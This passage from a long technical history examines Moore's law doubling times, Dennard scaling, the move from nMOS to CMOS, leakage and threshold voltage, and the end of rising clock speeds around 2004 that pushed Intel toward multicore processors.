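Transistor counts grew more slowly in processors than in memories, doubling about every two years on average up to 2000. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's "Law" prevails for 50 years* calculates almost the same average rate, 41% a year, for the largest processors from 1971 to 2015. Moore's rounded forecast was therefore more accurate for processors than for memories, although he had derived it from memories.

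For most of the period, a new technology generation arrived about every three years. In his 2003 talk, Moore said that the interval had recently fallen to two years, although he had expected the trend to slow by then. With a two-year interval, finer lines alone double density every two years, even if chips stop getting larger.

### Where 18 months came from

David House, an Intel executive, came up with the 18-month figure. *Moore on Moore*, an article in the newsletter The Chip Letter, quotes Moore explaining that House's figure was for computer performance, which also benefits from faster transistors. Semiconductor Engineering dates the 18-month figure to around 1975. It can hardly be earlier, since it builds on the two-year figure.

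Tuomi doubts that the figure could have come from such a calculation, because people were already using it in the 1980s, when, he argues, clock speed was rising too slowly. But his own data suggest that it was rising fast enough. The clock speed of desktop computers rose about fourfold in the first decade he covers. That is a doubling every five years, faster than the six-year doubling time in House's calculation. Combining five-year and two-year doubling times gives 17 months.

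A better objection is that doubling the number of components doesn't double the work a processor does. Tuomi finds that the number of instructions per second on Intel's processors rose about tenfold per decade in the 1970s and 1980s, a doubling time of three years. Moore's 2003 talk gives a doubling time of about 20 months for processor performance since 1971. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because counting instructions ignores how much data each one handles, and Moore's data continue through the late 1990s, when clock speed was rising fastest.

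People later applied the 18-month figure, which originally described performance, to transistor counts. In April 2002 Intel still claimed on its website that Moore had predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors would double every 18 months, a statement it later removed. The industry's 2001 technology roadmap defined Moore's law as doubling every 18 months, but used a three-year doubling time for its near-term processor forecasts.

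A doubling time of 18 months was close to correct for memory chips. A new DRAM generation with four times the capacity arrived every three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. For processors, 18 months was too short. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* gives a doubling time of about 24 months over 40 years.

### Did one doubling time ever fit?

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law "never was valid". He argues that memories and processors grew at different rates, that growth within each type was irregular, and that people chose chips and dates that fit the trend. Much of this is correct. The 18-month, 20-month and 24-month figures describe different quantities, and anyone who treats them as one law can find support for almost any rate in that range.

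Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, question whether growth was exponential. They examined transistors per unit of area between 1959 and 2013 and found six waves of growth. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth in six years is a doubling every 1.8 years. With three flat years included, the same growth takes nine years, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. A forecaster who looked only at the flat years would think that progress had ended.

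A curve with a separate rise and plateau for each wave has many more adjustable numbers than a straight line, so it will fit past data better whether or not the waves have a real cause. Manufacturers also introduce new processes in discrete steps, which produces some unevenness on any chart. The waves are also in density, so they don't show how the number of transistors per chip grew, which depends on chip area too.

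The irregularities didn't accumulate, which is the best reply to both criticisms. The Pentium 4 came out 29 years after Intel's first microprocessor and was only seven or eight months behind a two-year doubling schedule starting from that chip. The disagreements about the later rate are also smaller than the change in the mid-1970s. Until then, component counts on the most complex chips had doubled every 12 or 13 months, and no long-run estimate of the doubling time for the following decades is shorter than about 18 months.

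That reply holds only over long periods, and it depends partly on what manufacturers put on the chip. In 1997 the two-year rule predicted 18 million transistors, but the Pentium II had about 7.5 million, which put it more than two and a half years behind. Processors then closed most of the gap in three years, partly by including memory that had previously been on separate chips. When Intel added such memory to its Celeron processor in 1998, the count rose within a few months from 7.5 million to 19 million, an increase that would take almost three years at the two-year rate.

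## 1974 to 2000: smaller transistors run faster at the same power density

Doubling the number of components on a chip also doubles the number of heat sources, so density can keep rising only if each component gives off less heat. In 1965 Moore claimed that a smaller chip could run faster at the same power per unit area, but it was engineers at IBM who derived this in the early 1970s. Chip makers followed the resulting rules only in part, and by 2000 processors ran much faster and gave off much more heat than the rules implied.

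Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recounts how the work began in a department he ran at IBM. In 1970 the company wanted a memory chip to replace the magnetic drums and disks that bridged the gap between main memory and slower storage. Managers set a target of a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousandth of what main memory cost. This required dimensions of about 1 micrometre, a fifth of the usual size. Critchlow and his colleague Robert Dennard decided to shrink a 5-micrometre transistor that they understood well, keeping its electric fields the same, rather than design such a small one from scratch. A few days later, Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had worked out the theory.

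### Shrinking a transistor by a factor of k

Shortening the channel alone was not enough, because it brought the source and drain too close together. Each is surrounded by a depletion region, a zone of silicon without free charge carriers. Dennard (1981) recalled that these regions began to merge when the source and drain were less than about 4 micrometres apart. The gate then lost control of the channel, and the threshold voltage dropped sharply.

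The width of a depletion region is roughly proportional to √(V/N), where V is the voltage across it and N is the concentration of impurity atoms, such as boron, in the silicon. Dividing V by k and multiplying N by k therefore divides the width by k. If every dimension also shrinks by a factor of k, including the thickness of the gate's insulation, the new transistor is a scale model of the old one. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same at every corresponding point, so charge carriers move at the same speed and the insulation is under no greater electrical stress.

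Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) published the full set of rules, now known as Dennard scaling, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. When a transistor's dimensions and voltage are all divided by k, each logic gate takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on a chip of the same size. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it is multiplied by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k. The current through a transistor is proportional to the ratio of its width to its length, times the square of the voltage, divided by the insulation's thickness. The ratio of width to length doesn't change, so the current is also multiplied by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k.

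Delay is the time this current takes to deliver a charge of C × V, so it falls to (1/k) × (1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k of its former value, and the clock can run k times as fast. The energy used in each switching event, C × V², falls to (1/k) × (1/k²) = 1/k³ of its former value.

Multiplying the factors together, as the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) does, gives the change in power density:

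power density ∝ gates per unit area × capacitance × frequency × voltage²

= k² × (1/k) × k × (1/k²) = 1.

The extra gates and the faster clock would raise power density by a factor of k³, but the lower energy per switch cancels this exactly. Lower voltage accounts for two-thirds of that energy saving on a logarithmic scale.

The table applies the rules to one technology generation, for which k is about 1.4, and to IBM's fivefold shrink.

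| Quantity | Change | One generation (k = 1.4) | IBM's shrink (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Area of a logic gate | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Logic gates per unit area | k² | 1.96 | 25 |
| Capacitance per logic gate | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Clock frequency | k | 1.4 | 5 |
| Switching energy | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Power per logic gate | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
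| Power density | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a chip has a million logic gates, runs at 100 megahertz and uses 10 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size has almost two million gates, runs at 140 megahertz and still uses 10 watts. It can perform 2.7 times as many switching operations per second. If the designer makes the same changes but doesn't lower the voltage, the new chip uses nearly 20 watts.

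Dennard and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of transistors, one with gate insulation 100 nanometres thick and the other 20. When they rescaled the smaller transistors' voltages and currents by a factor of five, the two sets of current-voltage curves were very similar. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, because they were unsure of the channel lengths. Larger test devices on the same chip showed that charge carriers were about 10% less mobile in the more heavily doped silicon.

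Dennard had presented the early results in 1972 at the International Electron Devices Meeting, where Moore would revise his forecast three years later. Dennard recalled that many in the audience laughed when he proposed insulation only 20 nanometres thick, because they thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit. Critchlow writes that the scaled transistor resembled those in products of the mid-to-late 1980s, more than ten years later.

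The 1974 paper also identified leakage and wiring as exceptions to the rules. Leakage does not scale with the rest of the transistor. Shrinking a wire divides its length by k but its cross-section by k², so its resistance rises by a factor of k. Its capacitance falls by the same factor. The product of the two sets the signal's travel time, which therefore stays the same even though logic gates become k times as fast. Chip makers later eased this problem by keeping wires thicker than the rules prescribed, adding more layers of wiring and, in the late 1990s, switching to copper.

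### Fifteen years at 5 volts

The rules require a lower supply voltage in every generation, but for at least 15 years chip makers kept it at 5 volts. Early field-effect chips had used 10 to 20 volts. In the 1970s manufacturers moved to 5 volts so that their chips would work with TTL, an older and widely used family of logic chips. Many transistors of the late 1970s could tolerate more than 5 volts, so at first manufacturers could shrink them without lowering the voltage.

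By the mid-1980s the industry was seriously considering 3.3 volts. Critchlow recalls strong resistance from systems and marketing staff, because the industry had invested so much in 5-volt parts and connecting them to 3.3-volt parts was awkward. A less obvious technical reason to keep the higher voltage was that chips varied less in speed. For a given speed, a transistor designed for a higher voltage has a longer channel, so the same printing error is a smaller percentage of the channel's length.

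Constant voltage also made transistors faster, at a high cost in heat. If dimensions shrink by k and the voltage stays the same, current rises by k instead of falling by k. Delay then falls by k², and power density rises by

k² × (1/k) × k² × 1 = k³,

or 2.7 times per generation. Real transistors gained less speed than this, because charge carriers in a strong field approach a maximum velocity. Even if the clock speeds up only by k, power density rises by k², which means that it doubles every generation.

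Stronger fields also damaged transistors by accelerating electrons to high energies. Better transistor designs put off this problem until channels were about 0.6 micrometres long. Around 1990, concerns about heat and reliability led the makers of leading processors to lower the voltage, first to 3.3 volts, then to 2.5, and to 1.8 by about 1998.

Two papers that Mark Horowitz co-wrote differ on how closely voltage followed feature size after that. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) finds that voltage stayed near 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres down to the 0.13-micrometre generation, which is the proportional fall that Dennard's rules require. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues), a database of 790 processors, finds that voltage fell only with roughly the square root of feature size.

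Much of the disagreement is about the starting point. The proportional line starts from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres, while the square-root fit starts after the drop to 3.3 volts at 0.6 micrometres. The chip industry's own figures support the slower fall. *System Drivers* (2003), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), reports that voltage historically fell to 0.85 times its previous value with each generation. Ideal scaling would give 0.7, and the square-root fit would give 0.84. Chip makers therefore seem to have followed Dennard's voltage rule only partly, even in the decade when they came closest to it.

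### CMOS relieves the first power crisis

The industry could stay at 5 volts for so long because it changed its type of circuit. In the late 1970s most complex chips were nMOS, which uses only the kind of transistor that conducts when its gate voltage is high. In a typical nMOS logic gate, one transistor pulls the output down to ground when it switches on. A second transistor, the load, always conducts and pulls the output up towards the supply voltage. Whenever the output is low, current runs through both from the supply to ground, so the logic gate produces heat even when nothing is switching.

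With the supply fixed at 5 volts, the current through each load fell only slowly as transistors shrank, so a chip's power grew with the number of its logic gates. Horowitz and colleagues write that chips went from using about one watt to several, and that the last complex nMOS chips used more than 10 watts. Their example is a 32-bit processor from 1987 that could carry out at most 15 million instructions per second.

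CMOS circuits replace the load with a complementary transistor, which switches off when the other switches on. Engineers invented CMOS in 1963, but it needs more transistors per logic gate, and chip makers adopted it widely for processors only when heat became a serious problem. Its peak current is as large as that of nMOS, but Horowitz and colleagues estimate that the peak lasts only about a twentieth of a clock cycle. A CMOS processor therefore used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one.

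A tenfold saving equals 3.3 doublings, so if power density doubles every generation at constant voltage, the switch to CMOS made up for three or four generations without a voltage cut. That fits the history well, since feature size shrank through four generations at 5 volts, from 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to 0.5 in the mid-1990s. But the saving could happen only once, because CMOS left no more loads to remove. Power kept rising, and by the early 1990s CMOS chips had a heat problem too.

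### Two sources of clock speed

Intel's 4004 of 1971 ran at up to 0.74 megahertz and used half a watt. A processor described in 1996 ran at 200 megahertz on 2.5 volts and used 4 watts. Its clock was 270 times as fast as the 4004's, but it used only eight times as much power. It was a low-power design, and the fastest processors of the time used far more. By 1998 an Intel processor had reached 450 megahertz at 1.8 volts, and an experimental 64-bit chip had reached one gigahertz.

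Faster transistors account for only part of this growth. According to the ITRS, clock frequency historically doubled with each technology generation. A factor of about 1.4 came from faster transistors, as Dennard's rules predict, and another 1.4 from doing less work in each clock cycle.

Designers reduced the work per cycle mainly by pipelining, which works like an assembly line. Instead of finishing one instruction before starting the next, a pipelined processor divides each instruction into stages and works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Signals pass through only one stage per cycle, so shorter stages allow a faster clock. The Intel 80386 of 1985 had two stages, while a later version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Engineers also redesigned circuits such as adders so that signals passed through fewer logic gates in a row.

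A standard measure of the work per cycle is the cycle time divided by the delay of an inverter (the simplest logic gate) driving four others like it. Dividing by this delay cancels out the speed of the transistors. ITRS puts a cycle at about 32 of these delays in the 0.18-micrometre generation and 24 to 26 in the next. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock frequency had risen only as fast as gate speed, processors would have been running at about 500 megahertz forty years after the 4004.

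Other estimates of the split are similar over long periods. Critchlow finds that clock frequency rose about 3,000-fold in 25 years, with faster transistors contributing about 100-fold (6.6 doublings) and everything else about 30-fold (4.9 doublings). The other causes include the move to CMOS and better circuits and processor designs.

The evidence for the late 1990s is less clear. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) reports that manufacturers were then shortening transistor gates even faster than they were shrinking the rest of the chip. Its calculations imply that switching delays nearly halved every two years, enough to explain the whole 1.8-fold rise in clock frequency over the same interval. *CPU clock speed*, a comparison of the fastest chips from successive manufacturing processes, also finds no very pronounced effect from longer pipelines. But new processor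 designs usually changed several things at once, so that effect is hard to isolate. The number of gate delays per cycle is more direct evidence, and it was still falling at the end of the decade. This decline probably contributed to clock frequency growth throughout, though perhaps less than half of it in the late 1990s.

### Why cycles could not keep getting shorter

Each pipeline stage needs storage circuits to hold its results until the next cycle. According to the ITRS, flip-flops, a common type, take up two to three gate delays per cycle, regardless of how much work the stage does.

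Suppose that an instruction needs 290 gate delays of logic and that storage adds three per stage. With ten stages, a cycle lasts 29 + 3 = 32 gate delays. Doubling the number of stages to 20 shortens the cycle to 17.5, so the clock runs 1.83 times as fast. The next two doublings speed up the clock by factors of only 1.71 and 1.55. With 80 stages, storage takes up 45% of each cycle. The extra storage circuits also use energy in each cycle, and a longer pipeline means more work to discard when the processor guesses wrong about which instructions come next.

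A chip also cannot produce well-formed clock pulses less than six to eight gate delays apart, according to ITRS. Starting from 25 gate delays and dividing by 1.4 each generation gives 18, 13, 9 and then 6.5, so designers could keep shortening the gap for at most about four generations, even before accounting for storage and heat. After that, clock frequency could rise only as fast as transistor speed, by 1.4 times per generation, so doubling it would take two generations instead of one.

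Shorter cycles, like better packing in 1975, were bound to run out as a source of growth, even though the overall trend was still a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

### Power density rises about thirtyfold

Under Dennard's rules, power density should have stayed constant. Horowitz and colleagues find that it rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and 2005. Danowitz and colleagues report a rise of more than 32-fold from the release of the 80386 to 2005. The two papers share an author and both use data about commercial processors, so the second figure is hardly independent confirmation of the first. A 32-fold rise in 20 years is a doubling every four years. If the pace was steady, power density had risen about 13-fold by 2000.

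Horowitz and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to clock frequency, which grew faster than the transistors sped up because of deeper pipelines and better circuits. Larger chips added to total power but not to power per unit area. The figures in *CPU DB* suggest that voltage mattered about as much. From the 80386 to a Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock frequency rose 200-fold. Putting these numbers into the formula for power density gives

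16² × (1/16) × 200 × (1/4²) = 200.

If frequency had risen only 16-fold, as the scaling rules allow, power density would be 12.5 times lower. If voltage had fallen 16-fold, it would be 16 times lower. With both changes, power density would return to its starting value.

The observed 32-fold increase is about a sixth of the calculated 200-fold increase. Danowitz and colleagues credit chip designers with the difference. One of the designers' methods was clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip so they don't waste energy on switching. By the early 2010s, when the team analysed the data, such savings had stopped growing.

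The roadmap's rates for a single generation give a similar result. With twice as many logic gates per unit area, 0.7 times the capacitance, twice the clock frequency and 0.85 times the voltage, power density rises by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 2 × 0.85², or about two, before any savings from design. If the voltage stayed the same, the factor would be 2.8.

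## 2001 to 2007: voltage stops falling and clock speed levels off

By 2000, chip makers were lowering the supply voltage by about 15% per technology generation, half the cut that Dennard's rules required. Within a few years even that became impractical, because lowering the supply voltage also requires lowering the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. Every cut in threshold voltage increases the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off.

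### Why a lower threshold means more leakage

In a transistor that is off, an energy barrier separates the source from the drain. Heat gives the electrons in the source a spread of energies, and the number with enough energy to cross the barrier falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. It falls by a factor of e each time the barrier rises by kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. Dividing kT by the electron's charge q gives the thermal voltage, kT/q, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature.

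The threshold voltage corresponds to the height of the barrier. With the gate at zero volts, the National Research Council's formula for leakage becomes

leakage = I₀ × e^(−threshold / (α × kT/q)),

where I₀ is about 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width. The number α describes how well the gate controls the barrier. It would be 1 for a perfect gate and is generally about 1.3.

Leakage rises tenfold when the exponent increases by ln 10, or about 2.3. At room temperature, where the thermal voltage is 26 millivolts, this happens in a perfect gate when the threshold voltage falls by 2.3 × 26 = 60 millivolts. With α at 1.3, the threshold has to fall by 78 millivolts. Chips run hot, and at 100 °C the thermal voltage is 32 millivolts, so with the same α the required drop is about 96 millivolts, which the council rounds to 100.

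This calculation does not depend on the transistor's size, and the only way to lower kT/q is to cool the chip. Halving it would mean running the chip at about −125 °C. For small and medium-sized computers, the cost of refrigeration usually far exceeds the gain.

Lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts therefore multiplies leakage by 100 if each tenfold rise takes 100 millivolts, and by about 300 if it takes 80. With a perfect gate, leakage would rise over 2,000-fold, but from a much lower starting point. The table applies the council's round numbers to a chip with 100 million transistors, each 1 micrometre wide and switched off.

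| Threshold voltage | Leakage per transistor | Leakage of the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 800 millivolts | 0.01 picoamperes | 1 microampere |
| 600 millivolts | 1 picoampere | 100 microamperes |
| 400 millivolts | 100 picoamperes | 10 milliamperes |
| 200 millivolts | 10 nanoamperes | 1 ampere |
| 100 millivolts | 100 nanoamperes | 10 amperes |

Threshold voltages were historically around 800 millivolts. Halving that to 400 increases leakage 10,000-fold, but the total is still too small to matter. Lowering the threshold another 300 millivolts raises the total to 10 amperes, which produces 10 watts of waste heat at a supply of 1 volt. For many years chip makers could lower the threshold with almost no visible effect, although leakage was growing exponentially. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage had begun to affect the power of whole chips.

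### Insulation a few atoms thick

Dennard's rules also require thinner insulation under the gate. Chip makers had thinned it about 100-fold since the early 1970s, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). The older of the two sets of transistors in Dennard's 1974 paper had 100 nanometres of insulation, so about 1 nanometre remained. The New York Times reported in *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) that the most critical parts of a transistor were no more than five or six layers of atoms thick.

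Insulation this thin lets some current through, because an electron has a small chance of crossing a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. This is called quantum tunnelling, and the chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Raising the threshold voltage doesn't prevent this leakage, and cooling the chip hardly reduces it.

In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues found that in most transistors, more current still leaked from source to drain than through the gate's insulation. Thicker insulation leaks less but weakens the gate's control over the channel, so chip makers could not stop thinning it and keep shortening transistors as before. Dennard and his co-authors concluded that thinning had ended unless a new insulating material succeeded, as one did from 2007.

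### How the threshold holds up the supply voltage

The current through a switched-on transistor of this size is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3, the difference is 0.9 volts. If both fall by 30%, so does the difference. If the threshold stays at 0.3, cutting the supply by 30% reduces the difference by 40%, to 0.54 volts. A second 30% cut removes 47% of what is left. After a third, the supply is 0.41 volts and the difference is 0.11, an eighth of its original value. Such a transistor would be very slow, so once the threshold stopped falling, the supply voltage had to stay up too.

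The threshold voltage stopped falling where it did because designers were balancing leakage against switching energy. A higher threshold reduces leakage but makes transistors slower, and regaining the lost speed takes a higher supply voltage, which increases the energy of every switching event. Total power is lowest where a further small rise in both voltages would add as much switching power as it saves in leakage. Horowitz and colleagues, citing a calculation by Nose and Sakurai, put this point where leakage is about 30% of active power, the power used for switching. The optimum is broad, with total energy changing by less than 10% as leakage ranges from 20% to 100% of active power.

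Horowitz and colleagues therefore regarded the high leakage of new processors as intentional. Suppose a busy chip uses 100 watts for switching and loses 30 to leakage. Cutting the leakage to a hundredth requires raising the threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts. By their estimates, the supply voltage must then rise about 40% to keep the same speed, which nearly doubles the switching energy. The chip would use almost 200 watts instead of 130.

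For a simple 90-nanometre circuit at 80 °C, they calculated that the best threshold falls only from 189 to 182 millivolts as the supply rises from 0.7 to 1 volt. At IBM, Dennard and his co-authors similarly judged that thresholds had reached their best value in the 90-nanometre generation, at supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both the threshold and supply voltages in the next generation would increase total power for the same performance.

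Manufacturing variation made it even harder to lower the voltage. Dennard and colleagues reported that leakage varied tenfold between chips from the same process, equivalent to a difference of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage. Designers had to allow for both the leakiest chips and the slowest ones. In the researchers' model, a chip without this variation could use half as much energy per operation at the same speed.

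### Power density when voltage is fixed

Under Dennard's rules, lower voltage cancelled the heat from denser and faster circuits. If the voltage stays fixed while dimensions shrink by a factor of k, the formula for power density becomes

power density ∝ k² × (1/k) × frequency = k × frequency.

If the clock speeds up by a factor of k along with the transistors, power density rises by a factor of k², or about two per generation. If designers hold the clock steady, power density still rises by a factor of k, or about 1.4, because more logic gates share the same area. The table is for a 50-watt chip of constant area.

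| Voltage and clock | Power density per generation | Power after one generation | Power after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls by k, clock rises by k | same | 50 watts | 50 watts |
| Voltage fixed, clock held | 1.4 times | 70 watts | 100 watts |
| Voltage fixed, clock rises by k | 2 times | 100 watts | 200 watts |

The National Research Council put the practical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts, and getting close to it already took massive heat sinks and local fans. The chip in the table passes that limit in the second generation if its clock speed rises, and in the third if its clock speed stays constant.

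Chip makers had the same problem at 5 volts in the 1980s and solved it by switching from nMOS to CMOS. This time they had no more efficient type of circuit ready. A manufacturer who held power and voltage constant while raising the clock speed could use no more logic gates than before. The new chip would be half the size and 1.4 times as fast, instead of doing 2.7 times as much work.

Horowitz and colleagues saw three ways to hold power steady. The voltage could keep falling slowly, a smaller share of the circuits could switch in each cycle, or chips could get smaller. If the clock doesn't speed up, power density stays constant when the voltage falls by √k, or about 15% per generation, which had been the industry's usual pace. With a rising clock, the voltage has to fall by the full 30%.

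### The Pentium 4 and the end of Tejas

Horowitz and colleagues date the change in supply voltage to the 130-nanometre generation, or to the 180-nanometre generation before it for the fastest processors. On Intel's usual schedule, described in *CPU clock speed*, those generations began in late 2001 and late 1999. Danowitz and colleagues also see a slowdown from 130 nanometres on. They caution that the later trend is hard to measure because modern processors request their own voltage and data sheets list only the permitted range.

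Clock speed kept rising for a few more years because manufacturers could still let their chips run hotter. Intel took this furthest with the Pentium 4, whose long pipeline allowed very short clock cycles. Intel used its new 90-nanometre process to make a later version, code-named Prescott, which began shipping on 2 February 2004, according to The New York Times (2004). Classical scaling would have made the smaller chip cooler at the same speed, but Prescott became known for its heat.

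On 7 May 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported that Intel had cancelled Tejas, Prescott's planned successor, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. Tejas had been due in 2005. Intel moved its engineers to chips with two processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, the new schedule was 12 to 18 months ahead of the old one.

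Intel at first denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had led it to cancel Tejas. A spokesman told IT World Canada that bringing the dual-core chips forward made more business sense. Journalists suspected that heat was the reason. The Register (2004) suggested that problems with Prescott might have persuaded Intel to change course, and CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* repeated a claim that Tejas would have used around 100 watts.

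That number doesn't settle the matter, since Intel went on to sell a Pentium 4 rated at 115 watts. It also may not come from a working chip, since doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk* concludes that Intel probably built only samples for thermal testing. There is better evidence from eleven days after the cancellation, when The New York Times reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". The spokesman's denial is compatible with this, since Intel may well have been able to manufacture Tejas. But a hotter chip with little room for higher clock speeds was a worse product than an early dual-core one. Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems and technology group, said in the same report that "classical scaling is dead."

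### Several slower cores

Some researchers had argued since the mid-1990s for putting several processors on a chip. Few people paid attention while the performance of single processors was growing by more than 50% a year.

But those gains required more and more power and transistors. The National Research Council compares the Pentium 4 with Intel's i486 of 1989, adjusted to the same manufacturing technology. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast but used 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction. Doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its performance by only about 50%, according to the council, and the trend that Danowitz and colleagues fitted implies 29%. Using the extra transistors for a second processor instead allowed up to twice as much work.

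In *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, a set of slides from the chip maker AMD, Naffziger estimates that replacing one core with two and lowering both voltage and clock frequency to 0.85 of their former values gives 1.7 times the performance for the same power. That looks slightly optimistic, because switching power would be 2 × 0.85 × 0.85², or 1.23 times the original. To keep it constant, voltage and frequency have to fall to 0.79 of their former values, which gives 1.59 times the performance. Lower leakage at the reduced voltage may account for some of the difference.

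Even 1.59 is a large gain for no extra power, but it is available only to a program that can keep both cores busy. Most programs include some steps that have to happen one after another. If a share s of the work is sequential, n cores speed it up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n),

a relation called Amdahl's law. With 10% sequential work, eight cores run a program 4.7 times as fast as one, which is 41% short of the ideal. Adding cores without limit would never make it more than ten times as fast. Before 2004, an old program ran faster on a new processor without any changes. To benefit from more cores, programmers had to divide the work themselves.

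Slower cores could not save energy indefinitely either. Each further cut in voltage slows a core more than the last, and below some minimum voltage circuits stop working reliably. The council estimated that simpler cores could reduce the energy per instruction by at most a factor of about ten compared with the fastest single processors.

Dennard and his co-authors estimated that, with modest voltage cuts over the two generations from 65 to 32 nanometres, a chip could hold four times as many processors at the same total power, each about 32% faster. Under the ideal scaling rules, each would have been twice as fast. Their estimate assumed that engineers would solve the problem of variation between transistors.

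The industry changed direction quickly. According to *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, Intel planned to move most or all of its processors to dual-core designs by 2005. It told CRN that over half of its desktop and notebook processors and nearly all of its server chips would have multiple cores in 2006. Intel announced a dual-core Pentium Extreme Edition in 2005. In 2006 it replaced the Pentium 4 design with Core 2, which had less than half as many pipeline stages as Prescott. Naffziger's slides associate the move to pipelines of moderate length with roughly a doubling of power efficiency.

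### How abrupt was the change?

Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 450 megahertz in 1998 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. The table shows what followed. The figures for the first and last processors are mainly from Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*, and those for the other two from doc.surf.

| Year | Intel processor | Cores | Clock frequency | Rated power |
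|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Pentium 4 570J | 1 | 3.8 gigahertz | 115 watts |
| 2005 | Pentium D 820 | 2 | 2.8 gigahertz | 95 watts |
| 2007 | Core 2 Duo E6850 | 2 | 3.0 gigahertz | 65 watts |
| 2014 | Core i7-4790K | 4 | 4.4 gigahertz (maximum) | 88 watts |

In ten years the highest frequency in the table rose by 16%. At the earlier rate it would have risen about 32-fold, to roughly 120 gigahertz. Even 16% overstates the gain, since processors of this kind often reach their maximum frequency only when the other cores are idle. Meanwhile, the number of transistors rose from about 125 million to 1.4 billion. A few processors from other companies ran faster, such as IBM's Power6 at 4.7 gigahertz, but they did not restore the old trend.

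Growth in performance slowed less than growth in clock frequency. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) tracks how fast mainstream processors run a program on one core. By its estimate, performance rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004 and 4.6-fold over the next eight years. The doubling time lengthened from 20 months to about 44 months. The author drew the trend line by eye through results from three generations of tests, so these numbers are approximate.

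Hardware may also have improved less than the later gains suggest. Danowitz and colleagues found that scores on one test program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, had improved. Some "single-core" scores also came from runs in which the compiler could spread the work over several cores.

Accounts of the slowdown give different dates. Danowitz and colleagues say that clock frequencies have stagnated since 2000, which is too early for the fastest Intel chips. The National Research Council puts the break in single-processor performance at about 2004, and The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) places the end of Dennard scaling around 2005 to 2007. Much of the disagreement disappears when voltage, clock frequency and performance are dated separately. Voltage flattened first, in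 the generations that began between 1999 and 2001. Manufacturers then let heat output rise to its limit, and clock frequencies stopped rising within a year or so of reaching it. The slowdown looked sudden in 2004, but it was caused by voltage flattening several years earlier.

### Two endings at once

Clock speed had risen because transistors got faster and because designers fit fewer gate delays into each cycle, and both improvements stopped at about the same time. According to the council, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004. It then grew longer. Danowitz and colleagues attribute this reversal to power, because very short cycles waste energy even where they improve performance.

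The reversal hid continued progress in transistors. Suppose designers lengthen the cycle from 16 gate delays to 32, which halves the clock frequency if the transistors stay the same. If transistors then become 1.4 times as fast in each of the next two generations, their speed roughly doubles, but the clock frequency only returns to where it started.

Designers would soon have run out of ways to reduce the number of gate delays per clock cycle in any case. If that had been the only limit and voltage had kept falling as Dennard's rules require, clock speed could still have doubled every two generations at constant power density. With voltage fixed, even that slower growth doubled power density each generation. Air cooling could not remove the extra heat, so clock speed leveled off instead of rising more slowly.

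## 1999 to 2007: what the industry's roadmaps forecast for clock speed

The chip industry's 2001 roadmap forecast that processors would run at 6.7 gigahertz in 2007. Intel's Core 2 Duo of 2007 ran at 3.0 gigahertz, slower than the Pentium 4 of 2004. The forecast was too high even though engineers had known for decades that leakage would eventually stop the supply voltage from falling, and by the mid-1990s had a good idea of when that would happen.

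### Early warnings

Dennard and his colleagues gave the first warning in 1974, when they named leakage as an exception to their scaling rules. They wrote that "one must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were particularly concerned about memory chips, which lose data if too much stored charge leaks away.

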